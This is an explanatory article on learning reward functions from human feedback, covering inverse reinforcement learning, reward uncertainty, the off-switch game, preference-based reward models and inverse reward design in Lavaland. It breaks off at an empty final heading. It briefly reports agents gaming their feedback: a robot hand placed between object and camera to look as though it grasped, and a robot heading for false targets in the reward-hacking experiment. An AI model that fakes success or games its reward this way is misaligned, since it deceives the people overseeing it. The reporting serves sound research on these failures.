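# Reward uncertainty and learning human values from feedback in reinforcement learning agents

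## Reward functions, human signals and uncertainty about the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function determines the reward by assigning a number to states, actions or whole histories. This function is the agent's only source of goals, so if it omits something that people care about, a capable agent will give it up whenever doing so increases its total reward.

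People rarely state everything they want. Someone who asks for a coffee, for example, doesn't add that the cup should not be carried over the cat. One line of research therefore treats the reward function as something the agent has to learn. The agent assigns probabilities to several reward hypotheses, which are candidates for what the person wants, and revises them as people give demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or written statements. The mathematics of that revision is fairly settled. It is less obvious whether the uncertainty changes what the agent does, and in one common situation it does not.

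### The decision problem

Suppose a household robot carries drinks from the kitchen to a person on the sofa, with a pale rug in between. Researchers usually describe its situation as a Markov decision process. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a set of states (where the robot stands, whether it holds a cup, whether the rug is dirty), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything relevant about the past.

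A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its value is the total reward it collects on average, where a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t. An optimal policy has the highest value.

Suppose the designer gives the robot 1 point for a delivered drink, nothing for anything else, and a discount rate of 0.9. The route across the rug takes four steps and the route around it takes six. Crossing is then worth 0.9^4, about 0.66, and the detour 0.9^6, about 0.53, so the optimal policy crosses the rug even when the robot's wheels are muddy. If a dirty rug is as bad for the owner as losing 0.3 points, crossing is worth only about 0.36 and the robot should take the detour. The designer's rule is a proxy reward, a written or learned reward function that stands in for the true reward, which would capture what the person wants. The agent never sees the true reward directly, and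 it can't tell from the proxy alone that the rug was left out.

### Working backwards from behaviour

The owner, however, walks around the rug every morning, and the robot could watch. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. Stuart Russell posed it in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng gave algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They began by characterising the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They called the large size of this set degeneracy and identified it as a key issue in every version of the problem. To address it, they used a heuristic that picks the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives.

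Some such remedy is necessary because the set includes the reward function that is zero everywhere. Under that function, all policies receive the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including the owner's detour. The same is true of any other constant reward function, an example that *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds in many earlier papers.

Several plausible reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) gives a small example in which an expert keeps returning to a state s1. The expert's action there leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. This behaviour is consistent with s1 being the valuable state, but also with s2 or s3 being valuable and s1 being merely the way to get there.

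Even infinite data of the same kind would leave the reward ambiguous, and Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which ambiguities would remain. Some of these are harmless. For example, potential shaping assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. Along any route, the discounted additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so the ranking of policies does not change. No one can tell from demonstrations whether a reward has been shaped this way, but a robot that plans with the shaped reward behaves just as well.

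Some uncertainty about the reward becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations in which pouring fills the cup nine times in ten and spills once in ten. The demonstrations can at best determine the average reward for pouring, not the separate rewards for a full cup and a spill. If the robot then uses a worse jug that spills half the time, the average reward for pouring could be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, wherever an action's consequences differ between training and deployment, the data leave its expected reward unconstrained. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, so it does not cover simpler reward functions.

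An owner who walks around a rug may want to keep it clean, or may like the window along the way. As long as the furniture stays in place, a robot can act on either hypothesis and nobody will notice. If someone moves the rug under the window, the two hypotheses recommend different routes. Concept extrapolation, the attempt to extend a goal correctly to situations where nobody has defined it, starts from cases like this one. Varied demonstrations help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for a certain class of slightly random demonstrators, behaviour under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to a constant.

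### Noisy choices and a posterior over rewards

People also make mistakes, and an observer who assumes perfection has to explain every slip as a preference. The common fix is to model the person as noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational:

P(action) ∝ exp(value of the action / temperature)

Here the value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and acting optimally from then on. With two options worth 1 and 0, a person at temperature 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time, and at temperature 0.25 about 98% of the time. The person almost never errs at temperatures near zero and chooses almost at random at very high ones. Errors are most frequent when the options are close in value, which seems roughly right for people. Many papers use the inverse of the temperature, usually written β, so a large β means the person reliably picks the better option.

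Ramachandran and Amir put this model inside Bayes' theorem. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise reward and is not exploring, and that the expert's policy does not change over time. The observed actions then count as independent pieces of evidence, and

P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

The last factor is the prior, the probabilities before any evidence. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probabilities after it.

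The robot can apply this calculation to the rug. Suppose it starts with two hypotheses of equal prior probability: the rug matters (crossing 0.36, detour 0.53), or it does not (crossing 0.66, detour 0.53). At a temperature of 0.1, the owner would take the detour with probability 0.85 under the first hypothesis and 0.22 under the second. Observing one detour therefore raises the probability that the rug matters from 0.5 to 0.79. A second raises it to 0.94 and a third to 0.98. The all-zero reward function also becomes less probable, because under it the owner would choose either route with equal probability, and three detours in a row are evidence against that.

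So noise in the choices is informative, provided it follows the model. Skalse and colleagues confirm the general result that a noisily rational policy narrows down the reward function further than a perfectly optimal one, because the frequency of errors shows how much the person cares.

Real problems have too many possible reward functions for sums like these. Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which moves through the space of reward functions and updates the optimal policy as it goes. They tested it on random problems of 10 to 1,000 states with simulated experts who were decent but not optimal. PolicyWalk recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies had lower loss. Later samplers such as ValueWalk, from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), target the same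 posterior.

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show that even a prior that spreads probability evenly over all reward functions between −1 and 1 favours some behaviours before the observer has seen any. This happens because some policies are optimal for a larger share of those reward functions than others. They construct priors that treat all policies evenly. However, an observer who already knows something about people and their surroundings, such as a kitchen, would do better to use that knowledge.

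The model of the person matters at least as much. Someone who is still learning what they like violates the assumption of a fixed policy. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches such a person. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall shrinks towards zero over time, the observer can work out which action is best, but no method can guarantee an estimate of how much better it is. If the observer assumes that the person is noisily rational about an estimate that converges to the truth, the observer can estimate how much better the best action is from how often the person takes each action. Without any assumption about errors, the observer cannot use behaviour to separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make.

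### Comparisons, corrections and written rewards

Demonstrations are only one kind of evidence about the reward. The owner might instead pick the better of two routes, push the robot off the rug, switch it off, or type in a list of points. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one formula covers all of these. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, where each option stands for something the robot could do. They assume the person is noisily rational, meaning that the person is more likely to choose an option if the behaviour it stands for has a higher true reward. Signals differ in the set of options, which is often unstated, and in how those options translate into robot behaviour.

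| Signal | What the person chose from | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two routes on offer | the route itself |
| Demonstration | every route the person could have taken | the route itself |
| Correction | every push the person could have given | the planned route, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Switching off | pressing the button or doing nothing | standing still from then on, or carrying on as planned |
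| Written reward | every reward function the designer might have written | the behaviour it produces in the training environment |

A written reward function can be read as evidence about what the designer wants in the environments they had in mind, whereas a standard agent treats it as an order. The designer chose a proxy that works well in those environments, but many other reward functions would have worked as well there. A robot that reads the proxy as evidence therefore remains somewhat uncertain about the true reward.

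Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot in a small grid world that contains a rug. The robot doesn't know how much the person cares about staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If the person compares two routes that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot can rule out every hypothesis on which walking on the rug is good, but it learns nothing about how much the person cares about reaching the goal. A demonstration rules out more hypotheses, because the person also passed up all the routes that never reach the goal.

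Every signal is evidence about the same hidden reward, so the robot can combine signals by multiplying their likelihoods, as long as they are independent given the reward. It can also work out which kind of signal it would learn most from and ask for it. In the environments Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the best signal to request early, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

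The weak point is that the robot has to guess which options the person was choosing from. If the owner hits the off switch because the phone is ringing, a robot that takes this as a judgment of its route will learn something false. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### When uncertainty changes what an agent does

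Ramachandran and Amir prove that a robot with a posterior over reward functions needs only the average reward function to minimize its expected loss, and can plan as if that average were certain. For a fixed policy, the value is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, and the weights depend only on how often and how soon the policy visits that state. The rewards don't affect the weights, so averaging the policy's value over the posterior gives the same result as computing its value from the average rewards. The policy that is best for the average reward function therefore also has the highest expected value under the posterior.

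Suppose a robot believes with probability 0.6 that its owner wants coffee and with probability 0.4 that the owner wants tea. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. On average coffee is worth 0.6 and tea 0.4, so the robot brings coffee. A second robot, certain that coffee is worth 0.6 to this owner and tea 0.4, also brings coffee, so nobody could tell the two robots apart by watching them.

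If the robots can ask about the order, with 0.1 deducted for the interruption, the uncertain robot asks. It then gets the order right every time and earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, against 0.6 for guessing. The certain robot does not ask, because it has nothing to learn from the answer and would bring coffee anyway, ending up with 0.5. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the argument for replacing a distribution over rewards with its average assumes that the agent cannot learn more about its reward. That assumption fails when a human can step in. In assistance games, a human and an agent share one reward function that only the human knows at the start, so the agent's chance to learn is part of the problem itself.

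Asking is worthwhile only if the robot is uncertain enough and the answers are reliable enough. A robot that is already 95% sure the owner wants coffee can gain at most 0.05 from the answer, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for interrupting, so it will not ask. If the owner mumbles and the robot hears the right drink only 70% of the time, asking yields 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, the same as guessing. If it hears any less accurately, it should not ask.

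Averaging rewards across hypotheses assumes that they are measured on the same scale. If the tea hypothesis assigned 2 points to the right drink instead of 1, tea would average 0.8 and the robot would bring tea. Doubling a reward function does not change which choices are best under it, so a record of faultless choices cannot show which scale is correct. Under the noisily rational model, choices can show the scale, but only because the model assumes the temperature is known.

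Risk aversion is the other reason uncertainty can matter, and it applies even when the robot can learn nothing more. If water is also available, and is worth 0.5 to the owner whatever they wanted, a robot that maximises the average reward still brings coffee, which averages 0.6. A robot that maximises the worst-case reward brings water, because coffee and tea could each be worth 0. This caution lowers the average reward by 0.1. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues use uncertainty in this way in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treat a written reward as evidence about the intended one, then plan cautiously over the rewards that remain possible. Lazzati and Metelli add a technical difficulty. The set of reward functions that fit a demonstration has no upper limit on the size of the rewards, so the worst case over the whole set is infinitely bad for every policy. Someone has to impose a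 limit before the worst case can guide a choice, and it is unclear what bias any particular limit introduces.

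## Learning a reward from human comparisons in Atari games and simulated robots

The kitchen robot had only two reward hypotheses to weigh, but a simulated animal with many joints, or a video game the agent sees as raw pixels, allows far too many to list. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) handled such cases by training a reward model, a neural network that learns from human judgements to predict reward. Researchers had learned rewards from ratings and rankings before, but mostly on much simpler problems. This team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, made the approach work with the deep reinforcement learning methods of the time.

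The method was meant for tasks that a person can recognise when done well but can't demonstrate. Most people know a backflip when they see one, but few could steer a one-legged robot through it joint by joint. The agent may also need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for a person to watch and reward directly, but a reward model can score the parts that nobody watches.

### The training loop

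The system consists of a policy and a reward model, and three processes that run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of the reward that the reward model currently predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person picks the better clip. The person can also answer "tie" or "can't tell", and the system discards the pairs that nobody could judge.
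3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

The three processes run at the same time, so the reward function keeps changing while the agent learns to maximise it. The authors chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly, because these cope fairly well with a changing reward function. Requests for comparisons are frequent at first and become less frequent later. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show an untrained policy.

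Most of the judges were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. Their instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen", with a line or two about what counts as better in each task. For Atari games, they first had to play for five minutes.

### From choices to rewards

The reward model gives a number for every time step, whereas the person judges whole clips. Christiano and colleagues connect the two with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores. If r(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, then

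P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

When A leads by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 1 / 1.37, or 73%. It is 50% when the clips are tied and 95% when A leads by 3. This is the noisily rational choice rule again, with two options and a temperature of 1. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

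The system fits the reward model by reducing a loss. For each comparison, the loss is −log of the probability that the model assigned to the clip the person chose. If clip A's total predicted reward is 1 higher than clip B's, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when the person picks B. A surprising answer therefore changes the predicted rewards more than an expected one.

People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is far better, but the formula gives such mistakes almost no probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. With a gap of 10 between the clips, this correction reduces the loss from one wrong answer from 10 to about 3.

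The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the total of each 25-step clip by 125, so the predicted choice stays at 73%. The comparisons therefore cannot fix the zero point of the reward, and the authors shift the predictions to an average of zero. This is harmless as long as every episode lasts equally long. If the agent could end an episode early, adding a positive constant would encourage it to keep going, and adding a negative one would encourage it to stop. The authors had removed such endings, but they did so because ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad.

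### Results against the real score

The experiments covered eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and seven Atari games. All of these have a real score, which the agent could not see. In the games, the authors blacked out the part of the screen that displays it. They compared agents that learned from human answers, agents that learned from synthetic answers, and agents that trained directly on the real score. A program gave the synthetic answers by always preferring the clip with the higher real score.

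On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the real score. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the agents did slightly better than with the real score. The authors suspect this was because the reward model also gave reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward, which guides the agent earlier. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, which helped it learn.

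Atari was harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, agents matched or came close to those trained on the real score on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they came close more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never caught up. On most games, human answers worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. The Qbert agent trained on human feedback never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback beat the one trained on the real score. The real score rewards only overtaking, which a beginner rarely manages by accident, while the contractors tended to reward any progress towards it.

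The human results come from a single run per task, so small differences between games mean little, but the saving in human effort is much too large for this to cast doubt on it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience, taking three to five seconds per answer, for a total of between half an hour and five hours per task. For an Atari game, the authors estimate that the labour cost about $36 and the computing about $25.

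The researchers then tried behaviours that had no score and gave the feedback themselves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. The robot practised for about 70 simulated hours in that time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300.

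### Why the questions have to continue

In one variant, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and then trained the agent on a fixed reward model. The agent did badly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies repeated the same pattern forever.

The authors attribute this to the agent's behaviour changing as it learns, so that a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. Early clips show a beginner who presumably wins few points. Reward functions can match on a beginner's play but differ on an expert's, and the beginner's clips can't distinguish between them. This is the same ambiguity as in the example of the owner who walks around the rug, except that the agent reaches new situations by getting better at the game rather than because someone moves the furniture.

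Asking for more comparisons does not help if the person can't see what the agent is doing. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. Adding better visual depth cues fixed this case. The robot's behavior was an early, small example of an agent influencing the feedback it learns from.

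### Which clips to show

The reward model learns little from most pairs of clips, so the choice of pairs could matter. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble, or group, of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the same comparisons. Where the models disagree, the comparisons probably don't determine which prediction is right. Their disagreement therefore gives a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could remove, and takes little compute to calculate. The system drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it showed the person, and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most.

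The researchers tested choosing questions by disagreement against choosing them at random, and in some tasks choosing by disagreement made the agent worse. They called the method a crude approximation and wrote that questions should ideally be chosen by the expected value of the information. Two other choices had clearer effects. The reward model learned far more from a comparison of clips than from a comparison of single frames, and on the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical scores.

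The system used disagreement among the three reward models only to pick questions, not to guide the agent's behavior. It put the models' outputs on a common scale and trained the policy on their average. If the three models score one action 1, 1 and 1 and another 4, 1 and −2, both average 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safer one. Ramachandran and Amir's result about average rewards applies here: the uncertainty is useful only through what the agent can still learn. Pessimism, which lowers an option's score when the models disagree, is a separate use of the same ensemble.

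### Questions that a person can answer

Disagreement is an incomplete guide to choosing questions because it ignores how hard they are to answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would halve the possibilities if the owner answered correctly, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart and will guess. A popular rule at the time, called volume removal, was to ask the question expected to eliminate the most hypotheses. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same movement twice is an optimal question under that rule.

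They recommend expected information gain instead:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward hypothesis)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain answer. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be about their own answer, averaged over the robot's posterior.

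Suppose the kitchen robot still considers it equally likely that the rug matters and that it doesn't. If it offers two nearly identical detours, both hypotheses give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If it offers a detour and a route straight across, the owner might choose the detour with probability 95% under one hypothesis and 5% under the other. The robot still can't predict the answer, but the owner has a clear preference under either hypothesis, so the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If the probabilities were 73% and 27%, which correspond to a reward gap of 1 in either direction, the gain would be only 0.16 bits. An ensemble whose members vote for the clip they score higher would be split equally in both of the last two cases.

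In simulations, information gain led to faster learning than volume removal, and people who worked with a real robot arm found the information-gain questions easier. The robot should stop asking once the time or annoyance of every possible question outweighs the value of the information it is expected to provide.

In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that choosing questions by information gain can still waste some of them, because the aim is to identify every parameter of the reward function even though many different parameter values produce the same behaviour. They instead choose questions to learn only the differences that matter, such as those that change the ranking of behaviours. Their method beat plain information gain on simulated tasks and on a language problem with real data.

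### A posterior for a neural network

The formula requires an average over the posterior, which is hard to compute when the reward is a neural network. Bıyık and colleagues could sample the weights easily because they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features. A neural network has at least thousands of weights. Even a bell-shaped posterior over 5,000 weights takes a table of 25 million numbers to record how the weights vary together.

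In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) avoid this problem with a method called PreferenceEKF. They first train the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and record how its weights change. They then extract 200 directions from this record and let the weights vary only along those, which shrinks the table to 40,000 numbers. The posterior is then a bell curve in 200 dimensions, and the program can draw as many reward models from it as needed.

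After each answer, the program updates the posterior with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter compares the answer with the predicted probability and shifts the centre of the bell curve in proportion to the difference. The shift is small when the model was confident and larger when the prediction was close to 50%. Because the posterior carries the information from earlier answers, the program needs only the newest one, whereas an ensemble has to train again on all of them.

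Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 tasks built from recorded behaviour of simulated walkers, a hand that twirls a pen and agents in mazes. They limited each method to 60 questions and used synthetic answers, roughly 5–15% of which were wrong. They scored each method on how well its reward model predicted unseen comparisons throughout the questioning. PreferenceEKF clearly beat an ensemble of five networks and two other common methods. It tied with a method that samples the last layer of the network, but took about 12 minutes rather than 13 hours.

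PreferenceEKF did almost as well with random questions as with chosen ones (the difference was not statistically significant, p = 0.077), so the benefit did not come mainly from choosing the questions. The ensemble gained far more from choosing but still ended up behind. PreferenceEKF seems to have learned more from whatever answers it got because its posterior was better. When the authors switched to labels from a crowd of real people, no method predicted them well and none gained from choosing its questions. They think the crowd's preferences differed too much for a posterior with a single peak. Agents trained on the various reward models performed about equally well, so better predictions did not lead to better behaviour.

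### Chosen questions against random ones

Choosing questions at random had been hard to beat since 2017, and Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found one reason. They trained an agent to cross a square to a goal and plotted the clips that the disagreement rule selected. Most showed places that the current policy no longer visited. The answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they were little help in deciding what the agent should do next. Restricting the questions to recent behaviour helped substantially on standard robot tasks. *LEMUR* (2026) reports that, on a simulated running robot, random clips were enough to achieve most of the possible return, and that the amount of behaviour in each question mattered more than which clips the person saw. Christiano and colleagues had likewise found longer clips more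 useful per comparison.

Recent results are mixed for language models, where each comparison is between two written responses. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a model with nine billion parameters and used uncertainty about the reward to select which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000. Part of that gain came from other differences between the methods. The conventional method collected all its comparisons from the model before any training on feedback, much as in the failed Pong experiment, while the new one kept updating both networks and used a modified training rule.

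In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that selecting pairs had almost no advantage over using random ones in models of up to seven billion parameters, and it made each round about 20 times slower. Their rule first favoured prompts with varied responses, then pairs with a large estimated reward gap. A good reward model can already predict the answer for such pairs, so information gain would rank many of them low. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that rule than against choosing pairs on which reward models disagree.

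*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) comes closer to the 2017 design. An ensemble votes on the best of 20 responses to each prompt, and only prompts with a split vote go to the expensive judge. The ensemble labels the rest, and the language model trains on both sets. The ensemble never trains on its own labels, since that would reinforce its mistakes. With the same number of labels from the judge, this method produced better models than three rival methods, though on one of the two smaller models it only slightly beat the closest rival. The judge in all three of these language-model studies was another AI model, so they don't show how much the selection would save with human judges, who get tired and disagree with one another.

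## Treating a written reward as evidence: the Lavaland experiments

A robot can learn from comparisons only while someone is there to make them. Often, a designer instead writes a reward function, watches the robot behave well on a few test maps, and then deploys it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out how much the robot can still learn from that reward function alone.

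In the Lavaland experiments, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward function that rewards reaching targets and scores dirt above grass. The robot does well on every map she tries. Later it comes to a place with lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally drives straight through the lava if that is the shortest way.

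The proposed remedy assumes that a designer is likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment. Alice's maps had no lava, so a reward function with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote. The robot should therefore treat the two as equally likely.

### From a written reward to a posterior

Each square of the map has features, such as whether it is grass. A reward function is a list of weights w, one per feature, and a route's reward is w·φ, where φ counts the features along the route. If grass has weight −0.2 and dirt has weight 0.1, a route over two squares of grass and five of dirt earns 0.1.

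The assumption then becomes a formula:

P(proxy | true weights w) = exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the average feature counts of the robot's behaviour in the training environment when it follows the proxy. So w·φ̃ is the true reward of that behaviour, and β measures how reliably the designer picks good proxies. This is the same noisily rational choice rule, applied to writing a reward function. Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior over true weights.

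The normalising constant Z(w) adds up exp(β × w·φ) over every proxy that Alice could have written. It can't be left out, because it varies with w. Suppose two candidates for the true reward are identical except that one gives every route 5 more points. With β = 1, the higher-scoring candidate's numerator is e^5, or about 148, times as large, although Alice would have written the same proxy in either case. Its Z is also 148 times as large, so dividing by Z cancels the difference.

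To compute each term in Z, the robot must solve a planning problem to find out what it would do under that proxy. If each weight can take ten values, four weights require 10,000 planning problems and 50 weights require 10^50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. One draws a limited number of random proxies, plans once for each, and adds up only those terms. They found that it helped to include a term for the candidate w itself, as if Alice had written down exactly what she wanted. The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all routes on the training map:

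P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × [exp(w·φ̃) / sum over routes of exp(w·φ)]^β

The expression in brackets is the likelihood of a single demonstration with feature counts φ̃ from a noisily rational person whose true weights are w. Raising it to the power β has the same effect as seeing that demonstration β times. So the robot computes what it would have done on Alice's maps under her proxy, treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. It uses a larger β when it trusts her more as a designer.

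After this step, the numbers Alice wrote matter only through the behaviour they produce in training. Even if she had thought of lava and written −10 for it, the robot would ignore that penalty if her maps contained no lava. The robot also needs the right model of the environments she had in mind. If that model wrongly included lava, the robot would infer from the missing penalty that she doesn't mind lava. Computing the sum in Z requires a similar guess about the proxies she was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot gets such a set of options wrong.

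### Crossing the lava or going around it

No route on Alice's maps touched lava, so her proxy is equally likely under every lava weight, and the posterior for that weight equals the prior. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to −10, 0 and +10 per square. The short route crosses one lava square, and the detour's extra travel reduces the reward by 4.

| Route | If lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
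|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the lava | −10 | 0 | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Detour | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

A robot that maximises the average reward still crosses the lava, as the literal robot does, but one that maximises the worst-case reward takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore chose worst-case planning. Their robot samples weights from the posterior and looks for the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest.

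The detour saves 6 if lava is bad, but it loses 4 if lava is harmless and 14 if lava is good. Averaged over the prior, it loses 4. Caution therefore makes sense only if unfamiliar things tend to be worse than the prior assumes, or if a disaster is worse than its assigned reward. A designer who believes that unfamiliar things tend to be bad could put this belief into the prior. With probabilities of 0.7 for −10, 0.2 for 0 and 0.1 for +10, the average for lava is −6, and even the robot that maximises the average goes around. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the work, asked what to do about the prior, and the published version leaves the question unanswered. The range of weights also matters. If they ran only from −3 to +3, crossing would lose at most 3, which is less than the 4 lost by taking the detour, so the cautious robot would cross.

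Worst-case planning also depends on where the zero point is set under each hypothesis. Suppose someone shifts the rewards under each hypothesis so that crossing the lava always counts as 0. The detour is then worth +6, −4 or −14, and the cautious robot crosses the lava because 0 is better than the detour's worst case of −14. The shift does not change which route is better under any hypothesis, and the robot that maximises the average behaves as before.

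The robot therefore needs a sensible reference point. If the starting state is given zero reward under every hypothesis, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. If the average behaviour from training is given zero reward instead, the robot falls back on routes like the ones it took in training. In preliminary tests, the training reference did best, probably because the test maps looked much like the training maps.

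Taking the worst case separately for each square also worked much better than taking it once for the whole route. Suppose a route crosses one square of lava and one of swamp, both new to the robot, and the robot has drawn only two samples from its posterior. In one sample, lava is worth −10 and swamp +10, and in the other the values are reversed. The route totals 0 in both samples, so its worst case is 0. Taking the worst case for each square instead gives −10 for lava and −10 for swamp, a total of −20. A small sample may not include a hypothesis in which every new terrain is bad, but it probably includes a bad value for each one.

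### The four conditions

Lavaland is a grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The researchers ran four versions of the experiment, comparing how often a robot using inverse reward design and a robot that maximised the proxy literally took routes that touched lava.

In the side-effects version, the robot has an indicator for each kind of terrain, including one for lava that was never active in training. The robot's posterior over the weight on that indicator therefore remains broad, so the robot avoids lava when it plans for the worst case.

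The reward-hacking version has two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. Their readings always match in training, but the test maps include false targets, which one sensor reads as a target and the other as grass. Suppose the proxy relies entirely on the sensor that reports a target, with a target worth 1 and grass −0.2. The literal robot may then head for a false target if it is closer than a real one. But a reward function that relied on the other sensor would have worked equally well in training, and it would value the false target at −0.2. A real target is worth 1 under both functions, so the cautious robot goes there. Later concept-extrapolation experiments with the video game CoinRun use the same kind of ambiguity, between a coin and the wall behind it.

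With these indicators, inverse reward design reliably avoided both problems. The other two versions are harder because the robot has no terrain indicators. Instead, it sees 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. Side effects and reward hacking can occur together in these versions, because lava can look new in some respects and misleadingly familiar in others.

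In the version with raw observations, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares, aiming for rewards of 0.1, −0.2 and 1 respectively. Because each observation contained fifty numbers, many sets of weights agreed on these three terrains but disagreed on lava, so the robot avoided lava about as well as it had with ready-made terrain indicators.

In the remaining version, a classifier first labels every square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends on the label. All the methods did much worse. The classifier has no label for lava, and there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava square as a target. Inverse reward design also did worse because the behaviour it learns from comes from planning over the labels, while its candidate rewards are linear in the raw numbers. It had to find weights that reproduce the classifier's decisions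 while also estimating how uncertain those weights are.

So the method can cope with a designer who forgot lava, provided the lava still shows up in the robot's inputs. But the experiments had no human designer. The researchers drew the proxies at random for the first two versions and chose the target values themselves for the others. Another NIPS reviewer wanted to see the method tested on a real task with a reward from a person.

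### Rewards that people wrote

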